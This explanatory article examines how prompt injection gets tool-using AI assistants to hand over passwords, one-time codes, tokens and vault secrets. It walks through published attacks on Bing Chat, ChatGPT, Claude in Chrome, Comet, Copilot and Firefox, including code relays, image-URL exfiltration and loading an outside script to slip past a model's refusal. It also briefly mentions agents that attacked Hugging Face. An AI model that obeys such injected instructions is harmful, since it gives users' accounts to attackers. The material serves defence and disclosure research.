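# Prompt injection and the theft of credentials from AI assistants that use tools

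## Credentials, assistants with tools, and injected instructions

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. If a model can only hold a conversation, the damage is mostly limited to what it writes. An assistant, meaning a language model connected to tools such as a browser, an inbox or a command line, can do more harm because its tools often give it access to credentials. A credential is anything that proves an identity or a right of access to a computer system, such as a password, key, token, session cookie or code. An attacker who plants a few sentences on a web page or in an email may get the assistant to hand over a credential, and can then use it from another machine.

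### Kinds of credential

A password stays valid until somebody changes it, and the user sends the same string at every sign-in. An API key does the same job for programs that use an application programming interface (API), which is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. A service gives its customer a long random string, and the customer's software attaches it to each request. Many keys have no expiry date.

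OAuth is the standard that lets a user give one application access to data held by another company, such as a calendar. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the user approves the access, an authorisation server issues the application an access token, and the application presents the token to the server that holds the calendar. The application never needs the user's password, and the token can have a narrow scope and a short life; the sample token in the specification lasts 3,600 seconds. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the application can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

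A session cookie is a random value that a website gives the browser after the user signs in, so that the user does not have to sign in again for every page. *Session Management*, part of the identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases the continuation of a session on possession of such a secret. Anyone who copies the cookie can therefore skip the password prompt and any second check. Access tokens can outlast the session, and NIST warns that one may remain valid long after the user has left.

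A one-time code is a short verification code that works once and expires quickly. It serves as a second factor or lets a user sign in or reset a password. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows at most ten minutes for a sign-in with a code sent to a separate device, and requires the service to accept each code only once. An impostor can still pass a code to the real site before it expires, because nothing in the code ties it to the session of the person who typed it. For this reason, NIST does not count passwords or typed codes as phishing-resistant. It reserves that term for cryptographic methods that tie the response to the genuine site or connection, and so do not depend on the user's vigilance.

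Bearer use, as Jones and Hardt call it, is the property that matters most for theft. Anyone who has a bearer token can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. API keys and ordinary session cookies generally work the same way. Assistants work in text, and a bearer token is text that works equally well wherever it is pasted. The alternative is to keep a private key on the user's device, which uses it to answer a fresh challenge each time, so a thief who copies one answer gains nothing. NIST mentions an emerging specification, device-bound session credentials, that would give browser sessions this protection.

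Stolen credentials stay useful to an attacker for different lengths of time. NIST distinguishes short-term secrets, which are useful for a limited period, from long-term ones, which allow impersonation until somebody resets them. A verification code is short-term, a forgotten API key can remain useful for a very long time, and tokens and cookies fall at various points in between.

### One cycle of an assistant's work

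A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does these things by running the model's tool calls. It also holds the model's permissions and publishes its output. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes this division in OpenAI's coding assistant, where the model reasons at each step and the harness executes commands, collects the results and decides when to stop.

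When a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's unread email and draft replies, the harness first assembles the context. This is all the text the model has when it produces its next output: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far. The model then produces a tool call, which consists of a function's name and its arguments. In this case, the call is a request to list unread messages. The harness checks that its permissions allow the call and runs it. It then adds the result, the full text of the emails, to the context and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces an output with no tool call, which the harness shows to the user.

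He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the same loop in symbols. At step *t* the context is

*H*ₜ = (*T*, *A*₁ … *A*ₜ₋₁, *O*₁ … *O*ₜ₋₁),

where *T* is the user's task, the *A*s are the model's past actions and the *O*s are what the tools returned. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on *H*ₜ. An attacker who controls part of one *O*, a single email for instance, has changed *H* for every step that follows, without access to the model, the harness or the user's request. The model itself is unaltered. It does with the new context what it would do with any other.

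OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an assistant could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, enough to exhaust the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle in one pass. Their results accumulate in the context, which may therefore contain a stranger's web page, a colleague's document and the contents of a settings file together.

The model and the harness are separate parts, and developers can replace one without replacing the other. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex harness as independent of the model inside it. This separation matters for security because a harness without permission to send email cannot send any, whatever text is in the context. A rule that exists only as a sentence in the context depends on how the model weighs it against the other text there.

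### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. The target is usually the developer, whose restrictions or hidden instructions the attacker wants to get past. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in content that the assistant will read while working for someone else, who is usually the target. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, observing that people had until then assumed that the user did the prompting. Simon Willison, a software developer who keeps a running log of such attacks, credits Greshake and colleagues with the name.

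The researchers listed several ways to get malicious instructions to an assistant. An attacker can plant them in a web page or code file that the assistant may retrieve, email them to an inbox that the assistant reads, or trick the user into pasting them. The researchers tried this on their own test applications, in which simulated tools returned prepared content, and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where they hid instructions in invisible comments in pages on their own machine. The planted instructions steered the model in both settings. Bing Chat also accepted text from a page when the same text would have ended the session if a user had typed it, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. These demonstrations had no outside victims, and the researchers described credential theft as a possibility but did not carry it out. They wrote that effective mitigations were lacking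 at the time.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because the harness joins all their input, including the user's words and the results of tools, into one sequence, and the model computes its next output from the whole of it. Databases once had a similar problem, when text that a visitor typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. Developers can mark where the user's words end and a tool's result begins, and can train the model to give less weight to instructions in the tool's result. However, the marks are still part of the input, and the training produces a tendency, whose strength researchers can measure, rather than an enforced rule.

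A ban on instructions in documents would also be unworkable, because people ask assistants to follow the set-up steps in a manual or do whatever is on a list. He and colleagues exclude one such request from their definition of the attack. In their example, the user asks the assistant to complete the to-do list in a file that outsiders can edit, and so hands the decision to whoever writes the list. Much ordinary work falls between that case and a plainly hostile email. In such work, the assistant should take some details from a document, such as which colleague to write to, but not others. The wording doesn't show which details are legitimate, and an attacker can write in the tone of a company procedure as easily as in that of a command.

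Credentials can also leak without an attacker giving instructions. Developers sometimes publish code with keys left in it. GitGuardian, a company that sells leak detection, counted 23,770,171 hard-coded secrets in public contributions to the code-hosting site GitHub during 2024. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) repeat this figure in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, but caution that a detected key may not work. An assistant may also target credentials or systems that nobody told it to touch, as in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents responsible seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer in their own test worked.

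### The confused deputy

Computer security called the underlying fault the "confused deputy" problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, was stored in a system directory and kept its usage statistics there. The staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could update the statistics, but the directory also held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

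Hardy saw no fault in the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until the compiler received its extra permission. The compiler had both its own authority and the customer's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, since other sensitive files were in the same directory and some requests to write there might be legitimate. The staff added a way to switch between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so a customer with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

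An assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the user's signed-in accounts, files and keys, and it reads text from people who have no right to any of them. Kenney and colleagues, who work for a company that has its own credential vault, apply Hardy's analysis to assistants in this way. If anything, an assistant is easier to misuse than the compiler was. Tymshare's customer controlled only a file name, and the compiler's code determined everything else, whereas text in an assistant's context can influence which tool it calls, with what arguments and for what purpose. Credential brokers still apply part of Hardy's remedy. They are trusted components that add the credential to a request outside the assistant's view.

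### Asking, repeating and fetching

Where the credential is when an attack begins greatly affects how the attack works and what could stop it. The assistant may ask the user for the credential, repeat it from the context, or fetch it with a tool. The following three examples are invented.

Maria asks her assistant for the opening hours of a pottery studio. The studio's web page contains hidden instructions from an attacker, and the assistant ends its answer by asking her to confirm her place with the code that has just arrived on her phone. She types it, and the assistant includes it in its next web request. Restricting the assistant's access to her files and accounts would not have helped, because it had no access to the code until Maria supplied it. Only Maria's suspicion, the model's refusal to ask for the code, or a block on the outgoing request could have stopped the theft.

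Suppose a developer writes the key to a village library's catalogue service into the standing instructions of the library's website chatbot. A visitor then sends a message that leads the chatbot to recite those instructions, including the key. This is direct injection, and it works even if the chatbot can only reply to messages. Kenney and colleagues list user messages, source files, notebooks and tool settings as other ways keys enter the context. From there, a key may spread to the conversation history, logs, stored memory and error messages, and deleting the original message does not remove those copies.

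Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to look into a bug report about a recipe app. Anyone can file such a report, and this one contains text that leads the assistant to open the app's settings file, which holds the database password, and quote the file in a public comment. Assistants can also fetch credentials from an inbox, from environment variables (named values that an operating system passes to a running program), or from a cloud machine's metadata service (an address, reachable only from inside the machine, that provides its configuration and temporary credentials). An assistant with a command line may even send a file straight to an outside address. The credential then never enters the model's context, so a filter on the model's output cannot catch it.

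An attack can switch routes partway through. A password that the assistant fetched in one step stays in its context, so a later injection need only get the assistant to repeat it. The attack also may not require an unusual tool. He and colleagues separate attacks that call extra tools from those that alter the arguments of a call the user wanted anyway. They consider the second kind harder to defend against, because taking away tools does not help. If the developer in the example had asked for a public comment on the bug, it would have been reasonable for the harness to permit one, and only the comment's contents would have been wrong.

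Every route also needs an exit channel, any path by which data the assistant holds can reach the attacker. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out a "lethal trifecta", and he argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three. A designer can try to remove access to private data for repeating and fetching by keeping credentials away from the assistant. This helps less against asking, because an assistant that starts with no private data can still obtain a code from a user who is willing to type it in.

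## Assistants that ask the user for a password or verification code

In solicitation, the assistant asks the user for a credential on an attacker's behalf. The request appears in the usual chat window of a product the user chose to open, and it can refer to whatever the user has just said. It also doesn't pass through the mail filters and browser checks that can catch ordinary phishing, which arrives through emails or websites that imitate a bank or an employer.

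### Published demonstrations

An assistant can ask for credentials without any prompt injection if its developer is dishonest. In November 2023, OpenAI began letting paying customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, from written instructions. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, built one that offered to play tic-tac-toe and described it in *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* on his blog, Embrace The Red. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the GPT asked for an email address to provide a "personalized experience" and for a password as part of a "security process". It then inserted a hidden image whose web address contained the user's answers, and the browser sent them to Rehberger's server when it loaded the image.

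OpenAI's publication check rejected the first version of the GPT. Rehberger got a revised version past the check and made it available to anyone with the link, but not in the public store. He reported it on November 13, and OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable". OpenAI had received a report of the hidden-image leak in April, and the leak still worked when he published his account.

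Bing Chat, by contrast, was a legitimate assistant that Greshake and colleagues turned against its user with text hidden in a web page. One of their tests tried to get the user's real name, as a government might do to identify a journalist or whistle-blower. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the user's plans and work, and, on learning that the user was a journalist, asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once the user gave a name, Bing Chat used it to make a link look personal and urged the user to follow the link. The hidden text set only the goal, and the model generated the questions. If the user didn't answer the first time, it could bring the subject up again later.

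In another test, Greshake and colleagues hid text that told Bing Chat to convince the user that they had won a gift card and had to verify an account to claim it. Bing Chat urged the researchers to follow a link and added a deadline that was not in the hidden text. The researchers noted that such a link could lead to a fake sign-in page, or that the assistant could get the login details in the conversation and pass them to the attacker. Rehberger later listed Bing Chat among the products that had fixed the image leak. That fix blocks one way of sending data to an attacker, but it does not stop a model from asking the user for credentials.

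A third design puts the attacker's own alert or link inside the assistant's answer. *ChatGPhish*, which the security company Permiso published in May 2026, demonstrates this with ChatGPT's page summaries. The researchers added instructions to the description page of a software project, opened it in Firefox and asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the project and added what looked like an account notice about a new device, with a link to an outside address. In another version, the answer contained a QR code. A user who scans the code opens the attacker's page on a phone, where the desktop browser's blocklists and the password manager's check of the site's address do not apply. The attack worked equally well from an ordinary web page that the researchers hosted.

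Permiso blamed the way ChatGPT displayed the answer. ChatGPT included live links and images from the summarised page in its reply without labelling their source. OpenAI could not reproduce the first report, sent on April 29, and marked a fuller one as a duplicate of an issue somebody had already reported. Permiso's timeline, which ends with publication on May 29, lists no fix.

An attacker may also ask the user for an approval instead of a password or code. This can be just as useful to the attacker, because under OAuth an approval may be all that an application needs to get an access token. The Hacker News (2026) describes WebPromptTrap, a flaw in the open-source browser BrowserOS. Hidden instructions in an article made the browser's AI write a summary that persuaded users to approve an authorisation step. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.32.0.

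These cases need different fixes. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages might have protected Bing Chat's users, but it would do little about Rehberger's GPT, because the request for a password came from the developer's instructions, which models learn to follow. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from showing clickable links from a summarised page, regardless of what the model writes.

The researchers ran all of these attacks as demonstrations, and nobody outside the tests lost a credential. Real attacks of this kind would be hard to spot, however, because the service would record a sign-in with the correct code, and the victim might remember only a slightly odd question from an assistant.

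### Relaying a one-time code

To use a one-time code, the attacker has to make the service send it and then enter it on the real site within minutes. Suppose that Maria, who asked her assistant about a pottery studio's opening hours in the earlier invented example, uses a photo-storage service that signs customers in with a code sent by text message. The attacker's instructions in the studio's page make the assistant ask her two questions.

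| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The assistant offers to hold a place in a class and asks Maria for her email address. |
| 12 | Maria types the address, and the assistant puts it in a web request to the attacker's server. |
| 14 | The attacker's software enters the address on the photo service's sign-in page. |
| 17 | The photo service texts a six-digit code to Maria's phone. |
| 20 | The assistant asks Maria for the code, to confirm her booking. |
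| 38 | Maria types the code. |
| 40 | The assistant sends the code to the attacker's server in a second request. |
| 42 | The attacker's software enters the code, and the photo service issues it a session cookie. |

The text message is genuine and comes from the service's usual number at the moment Maria expects a code. Her only clue is the photo service's name, if the message includes it.

The attacker used the code 25 seconds after the service sent it, and NIST allows up to 600. A shorter limit would not help much, because Maria needs time to read and type the code even when she is signing in herself. Let *u* be the time an honest user needs and *d* the delay that the relay adds. A limit *L* stops the relay without locking out honest users only if

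*u* ≤ *L* < *u* + *d*.

In the example, *d*, the time between Maria's typing and the attacker's sign-in, is about four seconds. People differ by far more than that in how quickly they find their phones, so no single time limit suits everybody. Codes from an authenticator app have the same weakness. NIST requires a clock-based code to change at least every two minutes, and the service also has to allow for clock drift and typing time.

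Other safeguards on codes deal with different attacks. NIST caps consecutive failed attempts on an account at 100, so someone guessing a six-digit code has at most about a one in 10,000 chance of success. The relay needs only one attempt because it has the right code. NIST also lets services warn a user whose code has already been used. Maria would never see that warning, because she gave her code to the assistant instead of entering it on the photo service's site.

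Timing the attack is harder than it appears from the table. An attacker who plants text in a public page does not know who will read it or when, so the assistant in the example asks for an email address first. An attacker who emails the text to a chosen person already has the address, but still has to know when the assistant reads the message. If the service also requires a password, the attacker needs one from an earlier leak or has to make the assistant ask for that too. An assistant that can read the user's messages may be able to get the code without asking.

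### Why passkeys stop the relay

A passkey replaces the typed code with a pair of cryptographic keys. When Maria registers with a site, her device or password manager creates the pair, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each sign-in, the site sends a new random challenge. Maria unlocks the private key, usually with a fingerprint or PIN, and her device signs the challenge and the address of the site her browser is visiting. The real site verifies the signature with the public key and checks that the challenge and address are correct.

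The relay now fails at several points. When the attacker's software opens the photo service's sign-in page, the challenge arrives on the attacker's machine, which doesn't have Maria's private key. The assistant can ask Maria for her passkey, but she has no short string to type into the conversation. If the assistant sends her to a look-alike page instead, her browser finds no passkey for that address, and the photo service would reject a signature made for it anyway.

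NIST gives the same reasons in its explanation of phishing resistance, as quoted by The CyberWire, a security news service. NIST published its current requirements in July 2025.

A passkey protects only the sign-ins that use it. If the photo service still offers a texted code to customers who have lost their phones, the attacker can choose that option and run the same relay. NIST's guidelines provide for recovery codes for people who can no longer sign in normally. A passkey also does not protect against misleading approval requests like WebPromptTrap's, because the user may sign in to the genuine site with a passkey and then grant access to the wrong party.

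### Whether users would refuse

Maria could refuse to type the code. Many services tell customers never to share one, and a flaw in the assistant can't reveal a code that only she knows. If most people refused, solicitation would be a minor problem.

There is little direct evidence on whether users would give an assistant their password or verification code when asked. Greshake and colleagues played the user themselves. Permiso argues, reasonably, that people extend their trust in ChatGPT to an alert that appears in it, but did not test this on users. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports the result stated in its title, but people may guard a password more carefully than personal details such as their age or job.

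*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring compliance. In this experiment on romance scams, participants chatted with a human operator and with a language model that had the same instructions, and each eventually asked them to download and try an app. More participants complied when the model asked. They also gave the model higher overall trust scores, although the differences on two of the component scales were not statistically significant. Participants did not know that either partner was a machine, but when the researchers told them afterwards that one was, 20 of 22 correctly identified it. The experiment shows that a model can earn enough trust to get people to act on a request, but it had few participants and did not test whether people would give a code to something they knew to be an assistant.

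People's behaviour with older sign-in prompts gives some reason to doubt that they will carefully check an assistant's request for a password or code. Some services used to show a number on both the sign-in page and the user's phone, then ask the user to confirm that the two matched. NIST no longer accepts this method because users may approve without comparing the numbers. It cites "authentication fatigue" attacks, in which the attacker triggers so many prompts that the user approves one to make them stop.

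Refusal would also be easier if honest assistants never asked for credentials. An assistant that books travel or manages a website may need the user to sign in somewhere, and if it regularly collects codes in the conversation, its users would have no reason to be suspicious in Maria's situation. A rule that credentials never go into the chat would make any request for them a warning sign.

### The Model Context Protocol's rule on requesting secrets

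The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, now has a rule of this kind. A program called a server offers the tools, and a client in the assistant's harness communicates with it. Sometimes a server needs a detail from the user partway through a task. Vercel, a cloud-hosting company, points out that an assistant with no way to ask would stall or invent an answer. The protocol's way of asking is called elicitation, and its current rules, dated July 28, 2026, are in the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026).

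Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the client shows the user a short form and passes the answers to the server. Servers must not use this mode to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. The list does not include one-time codes, but the definition beneath it covers any secret that grants access or authorises a transaction. For secrets, servers must use URL mode, which the protocol's designers added in November 2025. The server supplies a web address and a reason for the request. The client shows the user the full address, asks for consent and then opens the page where neither the client nor the model can read what the user types. The server keeps the credential for later requests, and the client receives only confirmation that the user agreed to open the page. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding assistants to editors, has adopted the same division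 for the assistant's questions to the user.

URL mode creates its own phishing risk, and the Model Context Protocol specification gives an example. An attacker, Alice, starts a request on an honest server and receives a link for connecting an account at another company. She sends the link to Bob, who uses the same server. Bob signs in and approves the connection, believing it is his own, and the server attaches the resulting tokens to Alice's account. A passkey would not have protected Bob, because he visited only genuine sites. The protocol therefore requires the server to check that the person who completes the process is the one who started it, for instance by comparing the user identified by the browser's session cookie with the user who made the request.

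An honest server can follow these rules, but the protocol allows clients to support only forms, and with such a client the server may have no permitted way to ask for an API key. A malicious server can ignore the ban and collect a six-digit code through a plain text field titled "booking reference", since a field can have any title. The client must show which server is asking and let the user review the answer or decline, but it cannot reliably detect what the field is for. In URL mode, the user must judge whether the address on the screen belongs to a company they trust. The protocol recommends that clients highlight the domain and warn about suspicious spellings, but does not require either.

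The rule also applies only to requests that a server sends through the protocol's elicitation mechanism. Maria's assistant asked for her code in the ordinary text of its reply, as Rehberger's GPT did with the password, so a client that enforced every elicitation rule would not have blocked the request.

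## Verification codes and passwords read from signed-in accounts

Services email one-time codes on the assumption that only the account's owner can read them. Once the owner connects an assistant to the inbox, anyone who can steer the assistant with injected text may be able to get the codes too. The assistant does not need to ask the user for a code, so the user gets no chance to refuse.

### Why an emailed code stops being a second factor

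A second factor is useful because a thief who has the password still needs something else, which for an emailed code is access to the inbox. Many services also let people reset a forgotten password with an emailed code or link, and access to the inbox alone is then enough to get into the account.

Suppose Maria's photo-storage service sends its codes by email instead of text message, and Maria asks her assistant every morning to summarise her new mail. An attacker sends her a message containing hidden instructions. When the assistant reads the message, it follows them and contacts the attacker's server, so the attacker knows the assistant is active. The attacker's software then requests a password reset in Maria's name. The service emails a code, and the assistant finds it and sends it to the attacker in a web request. The attacker sets a new password, and Maria still receives her summary.

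Reading the code from a signed-in account is easier for the attacker than having the assistant ask Maria for it. Maria doesn't have to be near her phone or willing to type the code, and the assistant can read it within seconds of its arrival, before it expires. The attacker also doesn't have to guess when the assistant will be running, because the attack starts when the assistant reads the email. Maria may notice the service's message later, but by then she has lost the account.

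An inbox is an unusually good target because it contains private messages and accepts text from anybody. The attacker needs only a way to send data out to complete Willison's trifecta. Heinzelmann and Port, of the security company ERNW, found that instructions hidden from the user in a formatted email could still steer an assistant added to a Google Mail account.

Authenticator apps and passkeys remove the need for emailed sign-in codes, but someone with access to the inbox can still get into the account if the service allows recovery by email.

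### One email and three accounts

Zenity, which sells security software for AI assistants, carried out an attack of this kind on Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude read pages, click and type in the user's own browser. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* accompanied the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The researchers sent a test inbox a seemingly friendly invitation to coffee, with instructions hidden in the text and in an image. When they asked Claude to summarise the latest emails, it read the message and ran a script, as the hidden instructions directed.

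Claude in Chrome has a tool that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, on the page the user has open. The model refused to run openly harmful code, but the researchers got it to load an outside program whose real contents it did not see. The program ran in the victim's browser, which attached the victim's session cookies to every request, so Gmail treated the requests as the victim's own.

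To take over the victim's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, the program first sent the victim's email address to the attacker's server. There, a second copy of Claude in Chrome entered the address on Slack's sign-in page and passed the test meant to block automated programs. Slack emailed a confirmation code to the victim. The program, which was checking the inbox, sent the code to the server, and the attacker signed in. The researchers used the same method to reset the victim's password on X. Claude.ai emails a sign-in link instead of a code, and the program used that link to open a session, which gave access to the victim's past conversations and to any services connected to Claude, such as Google Drive.

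Once the program was running, the Slack code went from Gmail to the attacker without entering Claude's context. Even a model trained never to reveal a code would have had no reason to refuse, because it only had to decide whether to run a script that looked harmless. Claude also completed the summary, so the victim had no failed task to investigate.

Zenity first reported on December 27, 2025, that an email could make the extension run scripts. That report was closed as "Informative" on January 27, 2026. The researchers described the account takeovers in a second report on January 12. HackerOne, which receives such reports for Anthropic, closed the second report a day later as a duplicate, and Anthropic said on January 27 that it was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity says the flaws persist.

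Anthropic has since added two defences, described in its announcement *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Detectors called probes scan web content for likely injections, and a classifier compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's request. In Anthropic's own tests with both running, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. The announcement does not mention Zenity's attack or show whether the defences would stop it.

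### Codes in subject lines

An assistant with much less access can still leak a code. The free version of Microsoft's Copilot that ERNW tested could retrieve an email's subject, sender and time, but not its text, and some services put the code in the subject line.

ERNW demonstrated this kind of theft against the browser Firefox in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, published on its blog, Insinuator. Firefox can show a chatbot in a sidebar, with a button for summarising the current page. When the user presses the button, Firefox sends the chatbot a message in the user's name containing the page's title, some of its text and a request for a summary. ERNW made a page about ducks with a very long title and put instructions in the part that didn't fit in the browser tab. When the researchers pressed the button, the chatbot, Copilot, found the latest email with a verification code from the travel site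 Booking.com, took the code from the subject line and sent it to a server they controlled.

ERNW's explanation is that chatbot companies probably screen emails and web pages for malicious instructions but trust what the user types. Firefox had copied a stranger's text into the trusted message. A real attacker would also have needed the victim's email address to request a fresh code while the victim was on the page.

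The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, on October 20, 2025, and published their account on June 16, 2026. In the meantime, Mozilla limited the length of the titles that Firefox passes to the chatbot. ERNW considers a successful attack within that limit very unlikely, but Firefox still puts text from the page into a message sent on the user's behalf. The researchers could not repeat the original test because a bug had since broken the summary feature for Copilot.

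*SearchLeak* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes a similar leak from the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, that required only one click. A link to Copilot's search page can include the search terms, and Copilot followed those terms as instructions, so an attacker could put instructions in a link to Microsoft's own website. When the victim clicked, Copilot searched the mailbox and leaked an email's subject line through the address of an image, as Rehberger's tic-tac-toe GPT had done with a password. Varonis illustrated the theft with a subject line containing a security code. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and had fixed it by the time Varonis published on June 15, 2026.

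Restricting an assistant to subject lines still protects the contents of most emails. It protects verification codes only if the service sending them keeps them out of the subject line. ERNW's demonstration would have failed against such a service, without any change to Firefox or Copilot.

### Passwords in vaults and on signed-in pages

Browser assistants can reach much more than the inbox. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes this to inadequate isolation, because developers gave assistants the same access to data and credentials that the user's browser has. An ordinary browser stops one website from reading what the user has open on another, but an assistant can read a stranger's page and then act on the user's bank account or mailbox in the same task.

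In 2025, the browser maker Brave showed how such an attack might begin, using Comet, a competing browser with a built-in assistant from the AI search company Perplexity. Brave's researchers put text in an image that was too faint for people to see. Willison reports that when Comet received a screenshot of the image, it followed the text's instructions to open the user's Perplexity account page, find the user's email address and then open an outside page. An email address is not a credential, but an attacker needs one to request a sign-in code.

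Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a later attack that used Comet to steal passwords directly from 1Password, a password manager that stores users' credentials in an encrypted vault. The researchers sent a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and instructions much further down. When the user asked Comet to deal with the meeting, it opened the 1Password website. In the configuration Zenity tested, 1Password's browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and signed the browser in automatically. Comet found an entry, revealed the password, and sent the username and password to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them.

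A second version of the attack took over the 1Password account. Comet changed the account password and copied the Secret Key, which 1Password requires along with the password when someone signs in on a new device. The key is meant to stop a thief who has only the password, but Comet was already signed in to the account, where the user can view the key. Zenity notes that a second factor would have kept the attacker from signing in to the stolen account. Comet could still have read entries in the vault, which was already open.

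Zenity reported both attacks to the two companies on November 3, 2025. 1Password replied on November 24 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product or security model. It nonetheless published an advisory on January 30, 2026, and introduced two protective settings. One turns off automatic sign-in to the vault's website, and the other makes the extension ask before it fills in a password. Zenity says the two settings together would have prevented the attack, but users have to switch them on.

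Perplexity accepted the finding as a vulnerability. By February 13, it had improved its detection of injections, tightened its rules on confirming sensitive actions and given customers a way to block the assistant from sites they choose. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Perplexity also addressed the underlying problem in the browser. Zenity expects attackers to find new wordings that the improved detection misses.

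Credentials can also appear on an ordinary page that the user is signed in to. In June 2026, the browser-security company LayerX published a test of six assistants: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude in Chrome. The researchers asked each assistant to play a puzzle game on a web page. The game led the assistant to treat its tasks as fiction, and the last task sent it to the user's private code on GitHub, where the researchers had planted login details in a text file. All six assistants copied the details and gave them to the game's page, though no one outside the test lost anything.

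LayerX lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas as fixed and says Anthropic's patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without a fix, and the other three companies did not respond. LayerX did not say how many times it repeated the test, so its result shows that each assistant could fail this way, but not how often.

### The security code in the AgentDojo benchmark

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often assistants follow an attacker's instructions planted in the data they read while completing a user's task in simulated workplaces, banks and travel agencies. In one workplace attack, the planted text tells the assistant to send the user's Facebook security code to an outside email address. The benchmark pairs this attack with each of the 40 workplace user tasks, and these pairs are among its 629 security tests.

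Debenedetti and colleagues found that the attacks succeeded in less than 25% of tests against the best-performing assistants, and rarely when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

That finding is weak evidence about Zenity's attack. An assistant in AgentDojo fails the security-code test if it emails the code, so the model has to handle the code itself and has a chance to recognise the request as suspicious, whereas Zenity's researchers asked Claude only to run a script. The main AgentDojo results also come from one general-purpose attack that was not adapted to each model or defence.

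The benchmark also has design problems. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the planted text replaces the bill the user asked the assistant to pay, so the assistant cannot complete the task even if it ignores the attacker. This makes assistants look less useful under attack than they are, but it does not directly change how often attackers reach their goals.

### What approval prompts and site permissions stopped

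Most browser assistants can ask the user before they act. In Claude in Chrome's manual mode, formerly called "Ask before acting", Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says Claude will stay within an approved plan and ask again before using any other site.

Zenity's email attack worked in this mode as well, because the tool for running scripts could run on sites the user had not approved. In another part of the demonstration, the hidden text made Claude add Google Drive to the plan's list of sites. The user saw a plan to read emails and help with Drive, which seemed reasonable, and approved it. The injected program then gave the attacker access to every file in the user's Drive, and changing the password would not have removed that access.

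Anthropic could fix the problem with scripts by making the tool follow the same rules as Claude's other actions. The expanded plan is harder to fix because, if Claude writes or revises it after reading the attacker's email, the user may be approving something the attacker suggested. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* describes an earlier Zenity test in which Claude visited Wikipedia although the approved plan did not include it, so the harness had evidently not enforced the plan's list of sites.

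Site permissions are also too broad to protect verification codes. An assistant needs access to Gmail to summarise it, and that access includes the emails that contain codes. Comet sent out the stolen 1Password login by opening a web address, which looked like normal browsing and triggered no separate confirmation.

Approval prompts are more useful when the user has not asked for anything than when they appear during a requested task, such as summarizing the inbox, because an unexpected prompt is itself a warning. The Hacker News (July 2026) described a flaw that let other browser extensions start certain Claude in Chrome tasks involving the user's email, documents and calendar. The security company Manifold Security said the flaw was still present in the current version. In the default mode, however, Claude showed an approval prompt before it began, and a user who had given it no task had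 good reason to decline.

LayerX recommends that assistants ask before they copy data from a signed-in site. This would probably have exposed LayerX's own attack, since someone who asked for help with a puzzle does not expect a request to copy from GitHub. It would be less effective when someone wants an assistant to read email, because the request to read Gmail would be legitimate. People also learn to approve frequent prompts without reading them, as they do with repeated sign-in requests.

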